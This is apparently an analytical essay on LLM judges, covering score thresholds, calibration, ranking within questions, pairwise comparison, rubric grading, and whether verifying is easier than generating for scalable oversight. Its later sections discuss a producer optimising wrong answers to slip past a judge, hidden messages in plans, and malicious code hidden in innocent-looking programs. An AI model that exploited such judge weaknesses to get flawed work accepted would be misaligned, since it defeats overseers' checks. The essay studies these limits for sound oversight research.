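A threshold can be in the wrong place even when the scores are informative. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), a model scored candidate answers to arithmetic questions, and right answers generally scored higher than wrong ones. But many wrong answers scored above the default threshold of 0.5, and the model accepted more than one candidate on 55 of 200 questions.

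A developer can instead choose the threshold using answers of known quality, but this works only if some threshold on the scale rejects few enough good answers. Nie and colleagues used 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. To be reasonably sure of rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions in future, they could reject no more than one of the 100. They first scored each solution by how many of 16 votes were to reject it. At least two of the valid solutions had all 16 votes against them, so even the highest possible threshold rejected too many. The only safe choice was to reject nothing, which let through all 58 wrong solutions in the test. Their own method holds a separate vote on each proposed error and uses the highest count as the score. With that score they could set a threshold, which rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and 2 of the 50 valid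 ones.

A threshold that works for one judge may not work for another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found two essay judges that correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Correlation doesn't reveal this difference, because taking 200 points off every essay leaves it unchanged. Calibrating a judge on 30 to 100 essays that humans had already marked was enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

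A new version of the same judge can have a similar effect. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same research papers. From the earlier version to the later one, the acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points for Claude and 53 for Gemini, while repeating a review with the same version changed few decisions. A threshold fitted to the old version would no longer work, though the fall doesn't show which version was too strict or too lenient.

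A new threshold can't always correct for a change in the judge model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and no threshold can separate proposals with equal scores.

### What overall agreement hides

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across many questions. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a judge whose scores correlate well can also choose the best answer to a particular question.

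The study used 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from two Llama models. GPT-5 read one answer at a time and gave it a whole-number score from 0 to 100, without an explanation. Each answer also had a reference label from 0 to 1, which Landesberg treated as its true quality. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47.

Landesberg then used the scores for best-of-4 and measured how much of the possible gain they captured:

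recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice),

with each quality averaged over all questions. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

In Landesberg's example, the four answers to a question are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, it has to choose at random, so the expected quality is their average, about 0.74, and its recovery is zero. A recovery of 21.0% would mean an expected quality of about 0.78, still far from 0.90. But if the average quality is high compared with that of other questions, and the judge gives all four answers the same high score, this question improves the judge's overall correlation.

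The overall correlation combines agreement about which questions have better answers with agreement about which answer to a given question is better. To isolate the second kind, Landesberg subtracted each question's average score and average label from the scores and labels of its answers. The correlation between the remaining differences was only 0.27.

Differences between questions made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. If *b* is the correlation between the question averages, then

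0.47 ≈ √(0.74 × 0.81) × *b* + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27.

This makes *b* about 0.53. The question averages contribute about 0.41 to the overall correlation, and the ability that best-of-4 needs contributes only 0.06. If GPT-5 had given all four answers to each question their average score, it would have looked just as good by the usual measure, with an overall correlation of about 0.48, but its choices would have been random.

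Landesberg also tested five other judges on a sample of 500 questions.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within questions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the correlation within questions for every judge. The gap was smaller on a set of mathematics problems, where the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within questions. Only 30% of the variance in the labels for that set came from differences between questions.

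Landesberg took the reference labels as given, and errors in them could exaggerate the gap. The four answers to a question usually differ less than answers to different questions, so the same amount of label error lowers the correlation within questions more. GPT-5 may therefore order answers somewhat better than 0.27 indicates.

### Ties and direct comparisons

For 67% of pairs of answers to the same question, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score, although only 16% of pairs had equal labels. At least two answers shared the top score on 99% of questions. Some of these ties may be reasonable, because two of the four answers to each question came from the same model with the same instructions.

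GPT-5 also used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. Landesberg sees this as a major cause of the ties, but it doesn't seem to explain the low recovery by itself, since rounding a continuous score to 20 levels in a simulation reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The larger problem is probably that GPT-5 tends to use only a few of those 20 scores for answers to the same question. Averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of questions with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but improved the accuracy of the choice by only 3 percentage points.

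GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers both by scoring each answer separately and by choosing the better one, with ties allowed. Direct comparison worked much better than separate scoring.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the labels when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5 gave two answers the same score but their labels differed, comparing the answers directly let it pick the better one 78.5% of the time.

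The figures in the table are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs are easy cases that compare a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. When Landesberg added the unhelpful answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

The evidence that comparisons help is also less certain with four answers. In one analysis, they raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the questions had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six on smaller samples, recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with scores for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 questions, and 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores for GPT-5 on 40. Comparisons also used about twice as much text. The samples are small, and GPT-5's scores did so much better on these 40 questions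 than on the original 5,000 that the results are hard to compare.

Comparisons can introduce their own errors. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that judges were more likely to favour assertive, long-winded or flattering answers when comparing two answers than when scoring each separately. Yagubyan warned that comparisons may also produce a winner when two answers are equally good.

A judge can also score two answers while looking at both. *MENLO* (2025) had models rate how natural answers sounded in 47 languages, and the models scored more reliably when they saw two answers side by side. Seeing another answer helped more than seeing a few graded examples. But an answer's score may then depend on which answer it is shown with.

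### Scores that contradict comparisons

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's scores conflict with its own comparisons. Llama-3.1-70B scored answers from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, and the two methods disagreed on 23.3% of pairs. This figure includes pairs with equal scores where the judge preferred one answer, and pairs with different scores where it declared a tie, so the judge must have preferred the lower-scored answer in fewer than 23.3% of pairs.

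Wang and colleagues attribute the conflicts to information lost when a score is reduced to a whole number. Before a language model acting as judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. In one of their examples, the judge gave a probability of about 62% to a 3 and 38% to a 4, so the most likely score was 3. If the judge gave another answer a 95% probability of a 3 and 5% of a 2, the most likely score would also be 3, even though the judge's probabilities favour the first answer.

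Their remedy is to use the average of the possible scores, weighted by probability:

score = Σ *s* × P(*s*).

The first answer then gets 0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 4 = 3.38, and the second gets 2.95. They also ask the judge to use a 100-point scale and convert the result back to 5 points. Together, these changes reduced the conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. When they tested the changes one after the other on four judges, using the probabilities helped three of them more than the finer scale did. This fits Landesberg's finding that a judge may leave most of a fine scale unused.

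However, the new scores were only slightly more accurate. For Llama-3.1-70B, they were closer to the reference scores than the old scores were in 52% of cases on the 5-point scale and 55% on the 100-point scale. Part of the reduction in conflicts may come from breaking ties. If two answers have equal scores and the judge prefers one, the pair always counts as a conflict, so even breaking the tie at random would remove the conflict half the time. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested it mostly on models from 2024, so current judges may have fewer conflicts.

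### Partial credit

A more precise score is useful only if the judge can determine how much credit an answer deserves. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found that models could reliably flag incorrect proofs but were less reliable at assigning partial credit.

*RealMath-Eval* tested this on 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in exams, 16 for each of 14 problems. Experts marked every solution with a step-by-step rubric, and four language models then marked the solutions with the same rubric.

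| Judge | Exactly the expert's score | Off by 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

A second human marked 50 of the solutions and gave the same score as the first expert on 82% of them, and their scores never differed by 2 points or more. The rubric was therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently.

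The study examined the 64 solutions that Gemini 3 Pro mis-scored by at least 2 points. In 26 of them, it misjudged how severely to treat an error, often giving credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting. Giving the judges two marked solutions to the same problem didn't bring Gemini or Qwen above 40% exact agreement.

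The judges did better on solutions that language models had written in the style of students. Gemini matched the expert's score on 67.6% of these, compared with 37.7% of the real students' solutions. The study suggests that human errors are more varied and less familiar to the models. But software had transcribed the students' handwriting, and despite several checks, transcription errors could explain some of the difference. The two sets may also have differed in how many solutions were entirely right, and those require no decision about partial credit.

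Judges also tend to be too generous to weak proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), judges without a reference solution or rubric overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. For proofs that deserved 5 to 7, they gave 0.8 points less than judges with this material. The scores of weak and strong proofs were therefore closer together than they should have been.

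One response is to divide the rubric into small items, so that the judge gives many simple verdicts instead of one difficult score. *SWE Atlas* (2026) does this for programming tasks. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged 510 items five times each, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the judge in *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) agreed well with people, matching their marks of 0, 1 or 2 on 91.8% of 1,080 items. The most common disagreement was a 2 where humans gave a 1. However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that even the most advanced models make substantial errors on detailed rubrics for research and programming tasks.

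### Calibration and order are separate abilities

A judge can be well calibrated across questions but unable to rank the answers to any one of them, and the reverse is also possible. The table shows two imaginary judges.

| Answer | True quality | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, first answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Question 1, second answer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Question 2, first answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
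| Question 2, second answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Judge X is perfectly calibrated, because the answers it scores 0.8 have an average quality of 0.8, and those it scores 0.4 average 0.4. With a threshold of 0.6, it correctly passes both answers to Question 1 and fails both answers to Question 2, but it can't tell which answer to either question is better. Judge Y picks the better answer to each question, but any threshold low enough to pass the best answer in the table also passes the two worst.

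Correcting the scores afterwards doesn't give Judge X the missing ability. Calibration methods usually apply an increasing function, which raises or lowers scores but never reverses their order or breaks ties. When Landesberg calibrated the five judges this way, their overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Including answer length in the calibration broke some ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points, but the judges' preferences then agreed less often with the labels.

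Real scores can also resemble Judge Y's. Some methods score an answer by how probable a language model finds its wording. *Score × Decoder* (2026) found that such scores are, at best, comparable between answers to the same question, so they can help choose an answer but not decide which questions a model should decline to answer. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), new instructions shifted the judges' scores but hardly changed the order of the answers.

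A judge can also rank two answers correctly but misjudge how much better one is. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human both preferred the revised version of a program in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the judge's estimate of the difference was 2.8 times the human's. There was only one human rater, so it is unclear whose estimate was better.

A stronger judge isn't necessarily better at both ranking and scoring. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two models, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, judge descriptions of attempted landings. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite when it ranked a group of descriptions, but 1.8 points less accurate when it scored them one at a time. It gave so many of them a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs it was supposed to separate were tied.

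## Is checking easier than producing?

Many plans for overseeing AI assume that people can supervise systems that are better than they are at a task. The usual argument for this has three steps:

1. Verifying an answer is easier than generating one.
2. An overseer only has to verify.
3. So an overseer can supervise work that they couldn't produce.

The argument works only if "verify" means the same thing in both premises. Suppose a company has a model write software that none of its staff could write. The staff can confirm any reported bug within minutes, which is good evidence for the first premise if verifying means checking a critique. But deciding whether to release the program requires a verdict, and the staff could confirm every reported bug without learning whether any others remain.

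Even when both premises are about the same kind of judgment, checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard, just as a 200-kilogram barbell is easier to lift than a 300-kilogram one but still too heavy for most people.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth about how his views differ from those of Paul Christiano, who works in the same field. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano's slogan "verification is easier than generation" expresses a stronger belief, that verification is generally easy. If it were, Wentworth argues, people could delegate almost anything. One reply was that the two claims are separate and that the weaker one is often enough. A buyer may miss some of a refrigerator's flaws, but that is no reason to build one at home unless building a better one is easier than noticing the flaws. The weaker claim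 can help someone choose between delegating a task and doing it themselves, but it doesn't establish that the delegated work is good.

### The argument from NP

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a standard example of work that is easy to check. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but anyone given two numbers can multiply them in a split second and see whether they give that product.

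Computer scientists describe such cases with a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A well-known example is 3-SAT, the logic puzzle from Saunders and colleagues' experiment. If some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, that choice is the proof, and a computer can check it clause by clause.

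The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some questions have proofs that are quick to check but no quick method of finding the answer. Nobody has proved this, so Davidson and colleagues treat a conjecture as a theorem when they write that generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one for many problems in this area.

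The conjecture that P ≠ NP is a weak basis for claiming that checking work is generally easier than producing it, because a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. Wentworth makes this objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the accurate lesson is that checking is easier than producing among problems whose solutions are easy to check.

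NP is also one-sided, because it requires a short proof when the answer is "yes" but not when it is "no". Nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every 3-SAT formula that can't be satisfied. The same asymmetry often appears in oversight. A working attack proves that a program has a security hole, but there is usually no comparably simple proof that it has none. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of a plan that must not contain a hidden message. Even if the plan is harmless, it is hard to establish by reading it that it contains no message.

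Checking a critique is like checking a proposed solution to an NP problem, which is easier than finding one, because the critic supplies the proof. Judging whether an answer is correct is similar only when the answer contains its own proof, as a list of a number's factors does.

### Writing a program that stops

Wentworth also gives an example in which generating is easier than checking. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. A program that prints one word and ends is enough. But checking whether a program halts is the halting problem, and no method can solve it for every possible program.

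The comparison is between producing one answer of the writer's choosing and judging any answer anyone might submit. Several commenters thought this unfair, because checking the one-word program is trivial too, and the matching task for the writer, producing every program that halts, is also impossible.

Another commenter gives a more mundane example, in which the task is to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. A 12-inch pile is easy to make and easy to approve. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the judge can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a judge who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for a simpler one.

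Rejecting every answer that the judge can't verify leads to more false rejections but fewer false acceptances. This works well if the producer can find good answers that the judge can check. Many websites do something similar when they let users write in a simple formatting language but not in HTML, the code that makes up web pages. Some HTML is harmless, but it is hard to verify that a given piece is, so the sites refuse all of it and lose fairly little. The loss would be larger if the best solution to a problem were one that no judge could follow.

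The producer can also make the judge's task easier by supplying a proof. Commenters on Wentworth's post mention semiprimes, which are numbers with exactly two prime factors. Generating a large semiprime is easy for anyone who has two large primes to multiply. Checking whether a large number is a semiprime is hard without further information, because no fast general method is known, but it becomes easy if the producer also supplies the two primes.

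The same arithmetic as in Cook's example can make either checking or producing easier. Checking is easier when the task is to find the factors of a given number, but producing is easier when the task is to name a number with exactly two prime factors, unless the answer includes those factors. Whether checking is easier therefore depends on what the producer must deliver and what the judge receives.

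### How many answers are right

These two questions differ partly in that the first has one correct answer and the second has many. Chandak and colleagues explain why this matters using the imaginary flawless judges from their definitions.

If a question has a single right answer, anyone who can generate that answer can also give verdicts on proposed answers by comparing them with it. In the counting example, someone who has found 467 can immediately reject 533 and 466. For a perfect solver, giving verdicts is therefore no harder than generating the answer, apart from the work of recognising the same answer in a different form.

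The reverse is often impractical, because someone who can only give perfect verdicts has to try candidates one at a time. In the counting example, this takes 467 verdicts, starting from 1. Finding a 1,000-digit prime factor this way would take far longer than the age of the universe.

If many answers are right, trying candidates becomes much more practical. When a share *q* of the possible answers is right, someone who draws answers at random and has a perfect judge needs

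1 / *q*

draws on average. Suppose the question is not how many numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but to name one. Then 467 of the 1,000 candidates are right, and the average is about 2.1 draws. Chandak and colleagues compare this to throwing darts, where hitting the board gets easier as the board gets bigger.

Verdicts don't necessarily get easier at the same time, because the judge still has to know exactly which answers count as correct. In this example that's simple, since dividing by 3 and by 5 settles any case. Chandak and colleagues also give an example in which it isn't. A graph, in mathematics, is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. It's easy to produce two graphs that aren't isomorphic, for instance by drawing one with three lines and another with four. But judging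 whether two large graphs are isomorphic can be much harder if they have the same number of points and lines and look alike in other ways.

Chandak and colleagues describe judging whether two graphs are non-isomorphic as NP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as every problem in NP. That claim is a mistake, or at least unproven, although computer scientists know of no method that is fast for all graphs. The example still supports the weaker claim that, with the methods now known, producing a pair of non-isomorphic graphs is much easier than judging an arbitrary pair.

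Checking by critique is also easy here. If the two graphs are isomorphic after all, a critic can show how to relabel the points, and the judge only has to confirm that the lines match.

The argument about single right answers describes perfect systems and may not hold for real models. On questions with one right answer, the smaller models in Chandak and colleagues' tests scored lower on verdicts than on generation. In principle, each could have solved the question first and compared its answer with the options. Perhaps they didn't do this, or an option distracted them. The strict rule for scoring verdicts could also explain some of the difference.

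### Preparing the check in advance

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei is more optimistic than Wentworth, although he also lists exceptions. He measures difficulty mainly by time.

Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid against the rules. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a test of web research, may require searching hundreds of sites, but a proposed answer is often quick to check. In both cases, the judge decides whether the answer is right by testing it against clear conditions.

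Wei also mentions a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, and any layperson can quickly see whether it works. But a layperson can only judge the parts a visitor sees, and would not notice if the site stored passwords insecurely. The example therefore supports only the claim that the visible parts of a website are easy to verify.

For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, Wei thinks checking takes about as long as producing. That is true of a verdict, since the judge has to add every column. But if a critic claims that a particular digit is wrong, the judge can usually settle the matter by adding that column and looking at the one to its right for a carry, which is far less work than doing the whole sum.

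Some work takes longer to check than to produce. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

Wei suggests making checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes it trivial to mark the final answers in a mathematics competition, and good tests let a programming site check a submission without anyone reading the code. Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. This prediction leaves open how many important tasks are easy to verify.

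Preparation also shifts some of the difficulty to producing the answer key or the tests. If models write these, the verdicts are only as reliable as the key or tests.

### Judging one answer and listing them all

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well models judge single candidates with how well they produce something that separates all the right candidates from the wrong ones, such as a complete answer key or a set of tests.

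In one task, the model received 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit. A program can apply the rule exactly, so the right answers were certain. Another task used numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3".

In the programming task, the model either judged whether a solution was correct or wrote tests from the problem description. The researchers ran those tests on 2,464 solutions that they had already graded with a much more thorough set.

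The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. F1 combines the share of correct candidates that the model accepted with the share of accepted candidates that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| What the model produced | F1 of its verdicts on single candidates | F1 of what it produced |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the words that fit the rule | 0.761 | 0.475 |
| A list of the numbers that fit the rule | 0.978 | 0.760 |
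| A test suite for a programming problem | 0.742 | 0.442 |
| A short program that applies the word rule | 0.761 | 0.999 |

In the first three rows, the verdicts were much better. Larger models produced better word lists and better verdicts, but the gap remained at every size up to 72 billion parameters.

The last row shows the opposite result. The model was almost perfect at turning the rule into a short program, and that program sorted the words far better than the model did when it judged them one at a time. Writing a general check can therefore be easier than carrying it out, if the rule is simple and the prompt states it.

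A test suite is harder because the problem description doesn't contain such a rule. The suites written by the four Qwen2.5 models rejected about 94% or more of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the right ones. In a separate test with the 14B model, 70% of the suites ran properly but rejected a known correct solution because the model had worked out the wrong expected result.

Choosing what to test was much less of a problem than working out the expected results. When Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong expected results with the output of a known correct solution, the share of usable test suites rose from 21% to 69%, and these still caught about 95% of the wrong solutions. But this repair needs a correct solution, which an overseer who can't do the task may not have.

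In most of these experiments, the models answered without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues turned reasoning on for the word task, GPT-5.1's score for listing rose from 0.673 to 0.976, and the gap between its lists and its verdicts nearly disappeared. This is probably because the model could now go through the words one by one before writing the list. For test suites, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1. The gap seems to depend partly on whether a model can break producing an answer into a series of small verdicts.

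The models judged single candidates, not whole lists, so their results don't show that answer lists are easier to check than to write. In another experiment, the models reviewed lists in which the researchers had planted an error. After correcting for false alarms on correct lists, the researchers found that the models caught an added wrong word in about 30% of cases and a missing word in 9%, which is too close to zero to rule out chance. A reviewer can see an added word and challenge it, but has to think of a missing word, much as the writer should have done.

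Chandak and colleagues' dartboard leads to the opposite expectation about the effect of having many right answers, but the two results don't conflict, because many right answers make it easier to produce one of them and usually harder to produce them all.

### Recognising facts, solutions and good prose

Davidson and colleagues sort the gaps between generation and verification into three kinds by subject. A model has a factual gap when it can recognise a fact it can't recall, as people often can with names. It has a computational gap when it can check a solution it can't find, as in the examples from NP, and an aesthetic gap when it can recognise good work it can't match.

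The form of judgment tends to change with the subject. Davidson and colleagues test factual gaps with verdicts, but their evidence for an aesthetic gap in models is a ranking, in which models have preferred the output of stronger models to their own. They add that people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, which is enough for ranking but not for writing a critique.

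Their experiments concern factual gaps. They taught models invented facts and tested the models after every pass through the training data. The models consistently learned to give correct verdicts on a fact before they could produce it. For a while, verdict accuracy could be well above chance while generation accuracy was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, although in one small model it lasted to the end. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the invented ones, but the accuracy of their verdicts declined more slowly.

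This order makes sense. A model that only vaguely connects an invented medicine with an invented disease may be able to accept the right name and reject another, but it has to reproduce the name exactly to generate the answer.

Guessing also earns a higher score on checking than on producing. In a test with real facts, GPT-5.4 produced the correct final score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, an average of 84%. Random guessing would get 50% of the verdicts right but almost no exact scores. On a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 100, the model gets 68 for verdicts and about 50 for generation, which reduces the gap from 34 points to 18.

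More reasoning didn't meaningfully change GPT-5.4's accuracy at either task, unlike in Chen and colleagues' word task. This makes sense because thinking longer helps a model apply a rule but can't supply a basketball score it never learned.

For the same reason, the factual gap gives little support to the three-step argument. Davidson and colleagues found that models could neither produce nor verify a fact about an event when the training data contained too little about it. The gap appeared when the data contained somewhat more. An overseer with a similar memory could confirm some things they couldn't recall, but couldn't confirm a discovery that is new to everyone.

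Some earlier research pointed in the opposite direction, including West and colleagues' 2023 paper *The Generative AI Paradox: "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand"*. Chen and colleagues summarise the follow-up work as showing that models can generate things they can't discriminate. In their own experiment, Qwen2.5-14B similarly wrote nearly perfect programs for rules that it applied poorly itself. Both findings depend on what the model had to produce and what it had to judge, so neither is a general law.

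### Which disagreements remain

The table sorts the main claims by the form of judgment they are about.

| Claim | Form tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some solutions are easier to check than to find (NP) | Verdict on an answer that serves as its own proof | True if P and NP differ |
| It is easier to write a program that halts than to check one (Wentworth) | Verdict on any program, without a proof | True, but the judge can avoid hard cases by rejecting them |
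| Prepared keys and tests make checking easy (Wei) | Verdict with a reference answer or tests | True if the key or tests are good |
| Accurate verdicts can be almost as hard as answers (Chandak and colleagues) | Verdicts on all the options of a question | Supported, under a strict scoring rule |
| Models learn to recognise facts before they can produce them (Davidson and colleagues) | Verdict on one proposed fact | Supported for simple facts |
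| Models judge candidates better than they list them (Chen and colleagues) | Verdict on one candidate | Supported without reasoning; reasoning can close the gap for simple rules |
| A reported security hole is easier to confirm than to find | Critique check | Plausible, but the support comes from examples |

Several of these claims look contradictory only because they are based on different tests. Davidson and colleagues found verdicts more accurate than generation, while Chandak and colleagues found them about equally accurate. The figures for basketball scores show how both can be right. GPT-5.4 was correct on 84% of single verdicts and 50% of generated answers. If it had to judge the right score and nine wrong ones, and got credit only if all ten verdicts were correct, as in Chandak and colleagues' test, it would succeed with probability 0.80 × 0.88⁹, or about 25%, assuming its errors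 were independent. It would then appear much worse at verdicts than at generation.

Part of the dispute over Wentworth's post can be resolved in a similar way. One commenter argues that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security problem but quite easy, in practice, to verify a correct claim that it has one. Another replies that confirming one problem after another never justifies concluding that none are left. These positions are compatible, because the first is about checking a critique and the second is about reaching a verdict on the code.

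The commenters also disagree about how reliable a check has to be. One side points out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. The other answers that this is true only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing an error carried a death sentence. The first side replies that nobody would be competent to write papers under that penalty either. A fair comparison therefore has to demand the same reliability from the writer and the reviewer. A reasonable chance of catching problems may be enough to deter fraud, but it is not enough when a single missed flaw could do irreversible damage.

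Better definitions don't resolve the disagreement about flaws that nobody knows to look for. As with the undiscovered type of security hole described earlier, a critic has to find the flaw and people have to understand the explanation. The optimistic commenter looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and found the tricks fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once someone had pointed them out. The commenter asks for an example of a vulnerability that is still hard to confirm after it has been pointed out.

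A sceptic answers that the lack of such examples is very weak evidence, because people would usually fail to notice them even if they were common. The optimist responds that we can look for problems that take one hour to recognise, then ten, then a hundred, and that software offers an independent test. Someone who discovers a vulnerability can prove it is real by attacking the system, even if nobody can follow their explanation of it.

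That is a good answer for software, and it makes the disagreement partly testable. It helps less with a claim like Wei's diet, where the demonstration would take years, or with a plan that is unsafe to try. The contest entries also had known flaws, so they are evidence about how easily people confirm a flaw, not about how often critics find one.

The other open question is what happens when someone designs an answer to pass the check. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of wrong answers, and its errors are independent. A producer who can try a hundred wrong answers against this judge has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of finding at least one that passes. The 2% error rate would be accurate for ordinary wrong answers but would greatly understate this producer's chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

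Rejecting every unclear answer offers limited protection against this, because the producer is looking for a wrong answer that seems clear. The optimistic commenter expects that someone else could usually point out the trick, and that the judge would then see the mistake. Neither Wentworth's halting example nor the experiments by Chandak, Davidson and Chen and their colleagues can settle whether that is true, because none of them tested judges on answers that a producer had optimised to deceive the judges.

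## Training and selection: which judgment supplies the signal

A developer who trains a model on a judge's approval is in effect searching for answers the judge will approve, and what the model learns depends on the form of that approval.

Most of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer gets a number called a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely.

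| Scheme | What people or a reference supply | What a model outputs | What the optimiser uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | rankings of answers to one prompt | a number for each answer | differences between the numbers |
| Checkable answers | a reference answer or tests | usually nothing, because a program gives the verdict | differences between verdicts |
| Process supervision | a verdict on each step | the chance that each step is right | a score built from the steps |
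| Constitutional AI | written principles | critiques and revisions, then choices between two answers | revised answers as examples, then a reward based on the choices |
| Rubric rewards | a weighted list of criteria | a verdict on each criterion | the weighted total |

### Rankings from people

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and video games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Workers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt.

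A reward model then learns to give each answer a number, called its reward. Training adjusts these rewards so that the Bradley–Terry model fits the workers' choices as closely as possible. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between rewards, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They set it at the average reward of answers that workers had written themselves.

The optimiser also works with differences. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

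advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the counting question, and two of them give 466 and six give 533. The reward model gives −7 to 466 and −8 to 533. Each 466 then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each 533 about −0.6, so the optimiser makes 466 more likely. It would do the same if the rewards were 3 and 2, because the advantages reflect only a judgment that 466 is better than 533, not that it is a good answer.

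This can be useful early in training, when a model has no good answers to learn from. But it also means a rising reward doesn't show that the answers have become acceptable.

### Verdicts on answers that a program can check

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers now also use rewards that need no human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used mainly for mathematics and code, a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests.

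If two of the eight attempts give 467 and the rest are wrong, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the advantages are again +1.7 and −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward and every advantage is 0. The optimiser can't reward 466 for being close, but a question that the model never gets right also provides no training signal. An attempt that reaches 467 by a faulty method gets the same reward as one that uses a sound method.

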